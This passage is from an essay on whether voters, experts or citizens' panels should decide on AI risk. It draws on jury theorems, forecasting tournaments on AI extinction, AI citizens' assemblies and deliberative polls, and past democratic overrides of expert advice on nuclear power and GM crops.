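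In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the simulation to test when groups of experts do better than random groups. In the original, neighboring values are unrelated, so a program that does best on one circle is mostly lucky and has no particular advantage on the next. When Grim's team made the values vary more smoothly, the best programs also did well on new problems, and groups of them could beat random groups. The researchers warned against drawing broad conclusions from such models.

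Their result raises the question of how far experience with one problem carries over to the next. Someone who has found flaws in a hundred programs will probably be good at finding them in the next one. It is much less clear whether experience with today's AI models carries over to models far more capable than any human.

### Whether voters are above one half

Even the repaired jury theorem requires voters to be right more often than wrong. Porter and Gibbons argue that existential risk gives people a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They think voters are probably wrong more often than right on many important issues, including existential risk. They add that the best policy is often not on the ballot, and that voters who rely on parties or news outlets for guidance often choose them for reasons other than reliability.

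Their evidence about competence comes mainly from research on politics and economics in general. Nobody has measured voters' competence on existential risk, because nobody knows the correct answers. Vandamme likewise considers average competence extremely difficult to assess. People who know nothing and guess between two options are right half the time, so critics who claim that voters do worse than this have to show, for each question, that something systematically misleads them. This is possible, since salient dangers attract more attention than abstract ones.

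The point about ballots is harder to answer, because a majority may reliably choose the better of two AI bills even when both are bad, and the jury theorems do not cover how a good bill gets written.

### What forecasting contests have found

Some risk questions eventually get answers, and researchers have compared how well different groups predict those answers. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter did this in *How Well Did Experts and Laypeople Forecast the Size of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2021). In April 2020 they asked 140 experts and 2,086 members of the British public for ranges that they were 75 percent sure would contain the right numbers. The experts' ranges contained the right number 44 percent of the time, and the public's ranges did so 12 percent of the time.

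The experts clearly did better, but both groups were overconfident and their median predictions were far too low. The median expert predicted about 30,000 British deaths by the end of the year and the median layperson about 25,000, but the actual number was about 75,000. Both groups had seen the same early reports, and asking a million more people would probably not have fixed the error.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known comparison that covers AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters". The superforecasters had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, but most were not specialists in the risks they assessed. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe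 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the median was 12 percent among the experts and about 2 percent among the superforecasters. Participants earned rewards for persuading one another, but months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, AI systems achieved results that the experts had given, on average, about a 25 percent chance and the superforecasters about 10 percent. The median expert had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

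This result favors the experts on the speed of AI progress, but it does not show that they were right about extinction, since someone can correctly predict that AI will soon do well at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will escape human control. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and the people who did well on those questions did not tend to give either high or low estimates of long-run risk.

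The experts' estimates weren't independent, either. About four in ten experts had attended a meetup on effective altruism, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and whose members have long worried about AI. The experts could still be right, but 80 people who have read the same arguments provide less evidence than 80 who reached the same view separately.

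Newer studies have found similar errors. In 2025 the institute published a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on how AI affects the risk of a man-made epidemic. Most thought that no AI model would match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work until after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and a large sample of the public. In its first results, experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. Many of its questions are about 2030 or later, so it's too early to tell which group judges best over the long run.

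The superforecasters in these contests earned the title by being more accurate than thousands of other volunteers. Their record shows that people without technical training can sometimes match specialists, which counts against giving engineers all the power, but it is little evidence of how well an average voter would judge these risks. When the institute asked college graduates in the United States for the probability of extinction from AI, their median answer was 2 percent. When it asked others to answer in odds and showed them examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 30 million. People whose answers depend that much on how the question is asked probably don't have a settled estimate to contribute to a vote.

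### AI questions that fit the theorems

The jury theorems apply to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the vote, such as whether a model will help attackers shut down a power grid within a year. A vote on such a question is most useful when the voters have separate evidence. Grid operators, security researchers and the police each see different signs of trouble, so together they may judge the risk better than a thousand people who have read the same test report.

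Voting works poorly on very specific claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a panel voting on whether the planet will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. Even good scientists will probably reject the claim when it is true, because the evidence also fits 2.2 and 2.4. For the same reason, voters should not decide whether the risk from a model is exactly 4 percent. They could vote on whether it is above or below the threshold for a halt, or each give an estimate, with the average or median used as the group's answer. At a cattle fair in 1906, the median guess of an ox's weight was within 0.8 percent of the truth. But combining estimates this way works only if some people guess too high and others too low, and in the AI tournament most people erred in the same direction.

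Whether AI will cause human extinction also has a correct answer, but nobody can tell whether either voters or experts are more likely to be right than wrong about it.

It is less clear that there is a correct answer to how much risk is acceptable. Some philosophers doubt that moral questions have correct answers of the kind the theorems require. One variant of the theorems avoids this problem by assuming that each person votes for what they think is best for them. If voters usually judge this correctly, and their mistakes are independent enough, a majority will tend to choose what is best for most people. A truck driver probably knows better than a computer scientist how much harm losing a driving job would do. But a majority vote ignores how much is at stake for each person. Fifty-one people who would gain slightly from a fast release could outvote 49 who would lose their livelihoods.

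A vote on whether the government should halt a model combines both kinds of question, so its result can be misleading. Suppose three legislators agree that a halt is right if and only if the model is dangerous and the delay is bearable. The first thinks both are true, the second thinks only that the model is dangerous, and the third thinks only that the delay is bearable. Two of the three will vote against a halt, even though a majority accepts each of the reasons for it. If they voted on the two reasons separately, they would halt the model. Separate votes would also let a legislature put the question about danger to people with different sources of evidence, and the question about delay to the people who would have to live with it.

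## What citizens' panels on AI have done

Condorcet's voters judge with whatever they already know, whereas a citizens' panel gives people time to learn first, so it helps test the claim that lay people cannot judge technical matters. Unlike Brennan's uninformed voters, a member of a 40-person panel has several days to study and a real chance of changing the result. If members still misunderstand AI after that, the subject is probably too hard for them. If they do understand it, the wider public could learn it too, though a panel teaches only the few who take part.

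### Four days in Lausanne

In November 2025 the AI center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland together with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the members were chosen. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend for four days. The organizers then drew 40 people from these volunteers in a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views. People with a university education made up 49 percent of the volunteers but 37.5 percent of the assembly.

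A weighted lottery can correct only for traits that the organizers measure. About 2.5 percent of the people who got a letter volunteered, and they may have been unusually curious about AI. The group was also small, and even a random sample of 40 can easily differ from the public by 15 percentage points. A 24 to 16 vote would therefore not show that most Swiss people would agree after the same four days.

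On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the host center, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and data security. After more expert hearings on the second day, the panel members sorted their concerns into eight clusters, which they cut to five on the third day. On the last day they debated and approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI providers and users, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The EPFL AI Center calls the proposals a working basis for political reflection and reports no response from the authorities.

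### Assemblies on care and health

In Germany, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia set up an assembly on how digital progress and AI could help people live independently into old age. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, an account by a group that campaigns for such assemblies, says that 376 of 5,000 invited residents applied. The 78 members met on eight days between April and June 2026. They proposed a chatbot that would answer questions about long-term care and submit applications to insurers and agencies. They also wanted more robots in nursing homes, minimum standards for care apps and more communal housing.

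One member, Eva Dalyan, looks after people with dementia and at first thought her invitation was a joke. Many others had worked in health care or looked after relatives. Though lay people in computer science, they knew about care, which may be why they insisted that "neighborhood nurses" and other local contacts supplement the chatbot. The assembly handed its recommendations to the president of the state parliament on June 23. Parliament promised a debate among all its members, followed by discussion in committee.

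Ireland had a smaller panel on a similar subject. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that IPPOSI, which brings together patient organizations, scientists and industry, convened 24 people from September to December 2024. They made 25 recommendations, calling for strong legislation and for AI that always works alongside humans. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's press release *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The release attributes the idea to a year of evidence about AI's effects across society and does not mention the panel.

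### Deliberative polls for AI companies

A deliberative poll measures opinion instead of producing a joint text. A representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The organizers can also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to see whether opinions would have changed anyway.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford University ran the poll with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also served as expert panelists. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or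 financial ones. During deliberation they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

None of the companies appears to have announced a change as a result. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the findings as important but names no product or policy that changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards.

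In October 2025, Stanford also held a poll on the Colorado AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. With groups this small, a gap between participants and controls has to exceed roughly 9 points nationally, or 18 points in Colorado, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming about half of each group supports a measure afterwards.

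### What participants learned and how their opinions moved

Participants' opinions of AI have changed during deliberation. In October 2023, Meta held a forum on generative AI with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of the changes in opinion were significant and substantial. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes another Meta forum, with a control group of about 1,000 people. Participants in several countries saw considerably more benefit in AI after deliberating. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favorable view of AI at the end.

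Since AI experts are much more optimistic than the public, panel members may have learned what experts know. But a company that sells AI paid for one of these exercises and a center that studies it hosted another, so the briefings may have been too optimistic. Members may also have deferred to the people who taught them, as Lafont would suspect. Researchers could test whether the choice of expert matters by randomly splitting a panel and having a safety researcher brief one half and a company engineer the other. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, the choice would matter less than critics fear.

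The Swiss members came to see more benefit in AI, but this did not make them want less control over it. They still asked for a new federal office, an audit body and a levy. This is some evidence against the idea that people want regulation only because they know too little about the technology.

There is less evidence about how well panelists understand the subject. The EPFL AI Center highlights results on fairness and satisfaction, not knowledge. Outside AI, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell reported in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that participants in a British deliberative poll on crime learned many facts, though learning facts is easier than judging a technical proposal. *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026), from the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes such panels, goes further, saying that randomly selected groups have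 a record of good decisions even in highly technical areas. It cites Sciencewise, a publicly funded British program.

One of the Swiss proposals illustrates that difficulty. The members reasonably wanted a label proving that a human had created a work, and suggested that a tamper-proof digital signature might back it. A digital signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot show that the signer did not use a chatbot. A panel that stated the aim and left engineers to find the means would avoid this kind of mistake and fit Christiano's division of labor.

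### Who answers an open consultation

Governments more often invite comments from anyone who wants to send them. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three such consultations on AI.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models with openly available weights | A roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 | June 1 to August 4, 2023 |
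| Comments received | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
| Documented effect | None | None | A temporary expert group |

The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. The Colombian ministry did not attach its draft to the call for comments, and one respondent complained of having trouble finding it. Only one of the 73 respondents counted as an individual rather than an academic, a company or another organization. The final roadmap came out six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its staff had analyzed the comments and used relevant ones, but it did not show which.

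Australia made more effort. It held a virtual town hall for 345 people and several roundtables, and its published response linked public concerns to planned measures, including the temporary group of experts. But Aaronson and Moreno do not call any of the three governments responsive, because none really changed its policies to reflect the comments.

A panel reaches people who would never answer a government notice, probably including Dalyan. An open consultation is better at collecting information from people who already know something the government does not, but it favors organizations with staff to write submissions. Firms sent almost a quarter of Australia's published comments, and the government responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia, among others. A well-selected panel may still have little influence. Australia's consultation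 had a more clearly documented effect on government than any of the panels described here, though the German parliament has had only a few months to act.

### How much power the panels had

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers the Democracy Levels framework for such comparisons. This scale measures how much power an authority, such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process. The examples below apply it to a company's decision about how dangerous a model can be and still be released.

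| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company sets the limit alone |
| L1 | Informs | A panel gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The panel's limit applies unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The company must apply the panel's limit if that is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | Every major new model triggers a binding panel |
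| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1 and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* at roughly the same level. In that 2023 exercise, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic removed duplicates, adapted the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a released model. To reach L2, the company would have had to set rules in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's proposals.

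Meta has given more power to its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts on its platforms. This puts the board at L4 for those decisions, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The representative groups in these examples could only advise. Two of the paper's 14 authors work at Meta, which makes its low rating of Meta's forums more credible.

The German assembly also fits L1. Legislators may still ignore its recommendations, although the promised debate makes doing so more embarrassing. The Swiss assembly would count as L1 only if some authority used its advice.

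France's climate convention of 2019 shows that a leader's promise may not raise a panel's level. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the proposals of its 150 members "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation. The members made 149 proposals, but Ter-Minassian reports that the resulting law of 2021 weakened several key ones. Macron's promise sounded like L2 or L3, but without agreed rules for changing a proposal, the convention turned out to be advisory.

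More power would not always be better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can lock an authority into a poorly made decision, and few people would want a law that required the Swiss signature scheme. They think the case for giving up power is stronger when a decision, such as the safety threshold a model must meet before release, has large effects on outsiders who cannot easily opt out. By that standard, L1 is enough for questions about an agent's manners but looks too low for decisions about catastrophic risk.

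### Who chooses the question and the experts

Organizers can influence a panel before anyone votes. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, criticizes company exercises on these grounds in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. She asks whether a process can provide real oversight of the organization that commissioned it. She says that the public's input does not bind the companies, that some exercises used narrow samples or screened out people who knew nothing about AI, and that the companies set the agenda. The poll on AI agents, for example, asked how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. A participant who thought companies should not build agents at all would have had trouble saying so.

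Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know their systems best and can act faster than regulators, so it makes sense to improve companies' decisions now and judge them against current practice. This is a reasonable defense of better product design, but a weaker defense of letting a company choose the question when the answer might be that the company should stop.

Public conveners also frame the questions. North Rhine-Westphalia asked how AI could support old people but not whether it should. The Swiss members chose their own issues, but a professor from EPFL, the host, gave the main briefing, and one of the members' proposals called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may simply have thought this a good use of money. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they may not have been looking for bias, since respondents to the Swiss survey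 trusted universities more than any other institution. In the French convention, by contrast, some members felt that experts were steering them.

### Panels at the UN

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. Researchers and nonprofits used the event to campaign for a "citizens' track". The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) reports that they launched a white paper and a collection of case studies on more than 80 participatory exercises, which had involved over 200,000 people in five years.

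Davies's summary of the white paper, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks the leaders of such meetings to create "docking points" where they would hear and consider the results of public deliberations. The campaigners hope that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue. Connected by Data (2026), the nonprofit that runs the campaign's secretariat, acknowledged that the next steps had no dedicated budget at the end of July. In September, its *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* was still inviting people to help design a toolkit for the assemblies. If local groups recruit whoever is interested, the assemblies will resemble open consultations more than panels chosen by lot. The global assembly on the pace of AI that Landemore wants remains a proposal.

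### The question about catastrophe

None of the panels or polls described here asked participants how large a chance of catastrophe is tolerable. In the survey before the Swiss assembly, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than said the same about job losses. But the assembly's five issues were the state's role, education, work, the labeling of human creations and responsible practices. In their preamble, the members asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions autonomously, but they proposed no test or threshold. They may have heard little about catastrophic risk, since Salathé's introduction reportedly covered AI's history, workings, resources and Swiss projects.

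Panels have shown that ordinary people can discuss AI in care homes and workplaces and agree on what they want from it. They have not shown whether people can reason consistently about a small probability of an enormous loss, which is hard even for experts. A legislature could find out by asking two separately drawn panels how many times worse a given disaster would be than a year's delay. Each panel would hear from security researchers and from patients waiting for new treatments. If one panel answered 10 and the other 1,000, the legislature would have little reason to adopt either figure. If both gave similar answers after different briefings, the legislature could require an agency to use that figure by default and to publish its reasons for any departure. This would be an L2 process, one level above nearly everything governments and companies have tried in these cases.

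## When democracies overrode expert advice on nuclear power and GM crops

European voters and politicians have already had to decide how much danger to accept from two earlier technologies, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, which carry genes inserted in a laboratory. They often rejected most specialists' advice. Enough time has passed to check some of the results, though any judgment of those decisions depends on which results one counts.

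### A finished reactor that never ran

In June 1978 Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, decided to hold a referendum on a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, points out that the plant was complete and had every permit it needed. The licensing authorities had therefore judged it safe enough. Austrian scientists were divided, and had argued both sides in public debates that the government organized.

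On November 5, 50.47 percent voted against starting the plant. The Zwentendorf plant's website gives the margin as less than 30,000 votes, so about 15,000 people could have reversed the result by switching sides. Some people probably voted no for reasons unrelated to reactors. The conservative People's Party had withdrawn its support for the plant in 1977, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, and Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed in office and won an absolute majority the next year.

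Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978. The owners kept the plant for several years before selling its fuel rods and other parts. The Zwentendorf website gives the total cost as 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

Nobody can know whether the vote prevented an accident, but the plant would probably have run safely, since four German reactors of the same design series ran for years without a major release of radiation. Austria built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr instead, and its smoke harmed people every year it ran. The voters may well have been wrong in terms of expected deaths. But they were also choosing what kind of country to live in, and Austrians have shown little sign of regretting the decision.

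### Two German commissions and their questions

Germany made a much larger decision in 2011. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel, a physicist by training, extended the reactors' operating lives. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Within days Merkel's government suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors off the grid. It then sought advice from two bodies.

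The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of nuclear specialists, had two months to examine how well Germany's 17 reactors would withstand events worse than they were designed for. The German Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* reports that a tsunami like Japan's was practically impossible in Germany. Fukushima's defenses had been too weak for a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years, whereas German designers had allowed for earthquakes expected once in 10,000 years and floods expected once in 100,000. German plants also had more backup power than Fukushima. Older reactors did not do consistently worse, because their owners had added emergency systems to some of them.

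The panel found weaknesses, including poor protection against aircraft crashes at some older plants. It also said it had not had time to derive its criteria scientifically, so its ratings were not consistently reliable. But it found nothing to suggest that German reactors were as exposed as Fukushima's, and nobody had asked it whether Germany should keep them.

That question went to the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its 17 members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a trade union leader, the head of a chemical company and a prominent risk researcher, but no specialist in reactor safety. The commission worked for eight weeks and conceded in its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), that Fukushima had changed people's perception of the risks of nuclear energy but not the risks themselves.

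Members of the Ethics Commission disagreed about how to judge the risk of a nuclear disaster. Some held that the damage could spread so far and last so long that nobody had the right to weigh it against cheaper electricity. Others replied that every energy source has risks and that these should be compared. The Commission did not try to settle this, but it said that rational people need not judge a risk by multiplying damage by probability, and may consider one enormous disaster worse than many small accidents with the same expected toll. Both camps could support leaving nuclear power within a decade because they believed that Germany had less dangerous alternatives.

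That belief was essential to the members who wanted to compare risks, and it was a factual claim. The report warned that Germany could not simply replace its reactors with fossil fuels or with nuclear power from its neighbors, but also said that less risky sources could already cover for the eight reactors standing idle. The government had asked engineers how safe the reactors were, and bishops and professors whether the risk was acceptable. It had not asked either body to estimate which power stations would run instead and how many people their pollution would kill.

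Parliament approved the phase-out by a large majority on June 30, 2011. The eight reactors lost their licenses that August, and the last three shut down in April 2023, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. The engineers had made no recommendation about the future of nuclear power, so parliament did not, strictly speaking, override them. It decided which risks to accept, as Christiano thinks elected politicians should, but without an important part of the risk assessment.

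### What replaced the reactors

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) collected hourly data on German electricity from 2010 to 2017 and trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each power station would produce given demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions. They estimated the phase-out's effect by running the model with and without the reactor closures and comparing the results.

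Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Carbon dioxide emissions from the power sector were 13 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and emissions of three local air pollutants were about 12 percent higher. The economists combined these increases with earlier research on pollution and health, and estimated more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million, using a standard measure of how much people will pay to reduce small risks of dying.

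| Annual effect of the phase-out | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher costs of electricity generation and net imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Net cost, allowing for rounding | 12.2 |

These figures are less certain than they look. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion, though this method covered fewer pollutants and only people within 20 kilometers. Valuing a life at $3 million reduced the total cost to $6.4 billion, while assuming that the phase-out had sped up wind and solar investment reduced it to $10.4 billion. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.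 None of these changes makes the phase-out look worthwhile in a simple comparison of costs and benefits.

Other estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, estimates that the phase-out caused 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, reports 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons by March 2026. Its estimate depends heavily on the assumption that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced the reactors. The phase-out caused fewer deaths if it led Germany to build more wind and solar power, but nobody can observe how much Germany would have built had it kept its reactors.

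Critics of the phase-out have also made plain mistakes. The engineer Jan Emblemsvåg calculated in 2024 that Germany could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of hurrying to build renewables. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues, in *Critical response to the scientific article*, objected that he had double-counted by adding renewable energy subsidies to the spending they paid for. They compared this to a student who pays €300 a month for a car, €200 of it from her parents, and concludes that the car costs €500. That error does not affect Jarvis's estimate, which uses a different method.

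### Deaths in Japan after the accident

Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima and kept nearly all of them closed for years, while a new regulator wrote stricter rules and many residents opposed restarting them. Power companies bought imported fuel instead and raised their prices, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) used these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people bought when prices rose, and how many more died in cold weather as a result. In 21 large cities with about 28 percent of the population, they found roughly 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was about 4,500.

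Neidell and colleagues report that the accident itself killed fewer people, with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. A later count of more than 2,300 evacuation deaths narrows the gap but does not close it. Most of the evacuation deaths came from hastily moving frail people out of hospitals and homes, so caution rather than radiation may have caused most of the accident's deaths.

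*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) offers a rival explanation for what happened afterwards. It compared regions with different electricity-saving targets and found that government campaigns to save power raised mortality, especially on very hot days. The news site Context reports the estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among the elderly. Both explanations could be right, since the deaths Neidell describes occurred in winter rather than summer. But He and Tanaka attribute most of the fall in electricity use to appeals and other non-monetary incentives, which makes it harder to blame prices. It also makes the deaths look less like an unavoidable result of closing reactors, because the government could have told old people to keep their air conditioners on.

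Both findings suggest that shutting down a dangerous technology can itself be dangerous. They do not show that officials should have restarted the reactors at once, because the same utilities and regulators had just let a plant run with defenses too weak for a predictable tsunami.

### How the nuclear experts went wrong

The most influential attempt to calculate the danger of reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who directed it. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for the three-year project. Some of the agency's officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over its regulatory work.

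Rasmussen's team used fault trees, in which an engineer starts with a disaster, such as a melted reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the main cooling system fails once in 100 years and its backup fails in 1 percent of those cases, the plant should lose both about once in 10,000 years. But that is only right if nothing disables both systems at once. If a once-in-1,000-years flood would disable both, the risk is at least ten times as high. This is roughly what happened at Fukushima, where the water knocked out most of the emergency generators along with the electrical equipment.

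The team concluded that a given reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years. The executive summary stated that an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many. Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. According to the NRC's own history, the group praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones".

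In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and called the study's peer review inadequate. According to Chilk's *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1979), it had its staff send the criticism to everyone known to have received the original. *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television program, told viewers that the government had been "peddling" reassurance about nuclear safety, some of it unfounded. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

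The Three Mile Island accident both strengthened and weakened the study's credibility. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. The engineers had understood how accidents could happen better than how often they would happen.

The worldwide record gives a rough test of Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima, so the expected number of meltdowns was 0.7. But three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, destroyed five reactors. If Rasmussen's rate had been right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4 percent.

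The test is not quite fair to Rasmussen. His team studied two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed. American reactors have had one meltdown in more than 4,500 reactor-years, and his rate implies about a one in five chance of at least one meltdown in that many reactor-years. But the wrecked reactors at Fukushima closely resembled one of the two he studied, and anyone who used his rate for the whole world would have been far too confident.

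Germany's Ethics Commission was right that Fukushima had not changed the physical danger of any German reactor, but a third major accident was evidence that earlier estimates of the risk had been too low. Germans were therefore not irrational to trust the engineers less afterwards.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a Fukushima-sized accident would have to be for the reactor phase-out's benefits to exceed its costs. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, that the phase-out cost about $250 billion over 21 years, and that an accident would cost $750 billion. On those assumptions, the break-even probability is one in three. It falls to between 9 and 25 percent with the lower costs in the published paper.

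Closing 17 reactors ten years early avoids about 170 reactor-years of operation. The chance of an accident in that time is a little under 1 percent at Rasmussen's rate and about 3.5 percent at the worldwide rate of three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years. So even someone who ignored the engineers' predictions and used only the accident record should have kept the reactors, unless an accident in a crowded country would cost about $2 trillion or more. Someone who refuses to weigh catastrophes by their expected cost could still have closed the reactors.

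The public was right to doubt the official numbers but probably wrong about what to do. Deschenes (2022) notes in *Out of phase* that 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015. He suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident more easily than deaths from air pollution, which doctors can rarely trace to one power station.

### Europe stops approving GM crops

The dispute over GM crops began at a bad time for European experts. The first ships carrying GM soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught mad cow disease from beef. About 180 people in Britain eventually died of it. Government advisers had concluded in 1989 that the disease was unlikely to affect people, though they warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

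From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops or foods for more than five years, although its scientific committees had cleared several and no law required a pause. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing GM products, and the Commission did not push approvals through.

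The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" and that national bans in six EU countries did not rest on proper risk assessments, since the EU's own scientists had already assessed the products and found no reason to ban them. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. Trade law lets a country choose how much protection from food risks it wants but requires a risk assessment to support any restrictions, so public opposition alone is a weak defence of a ban.

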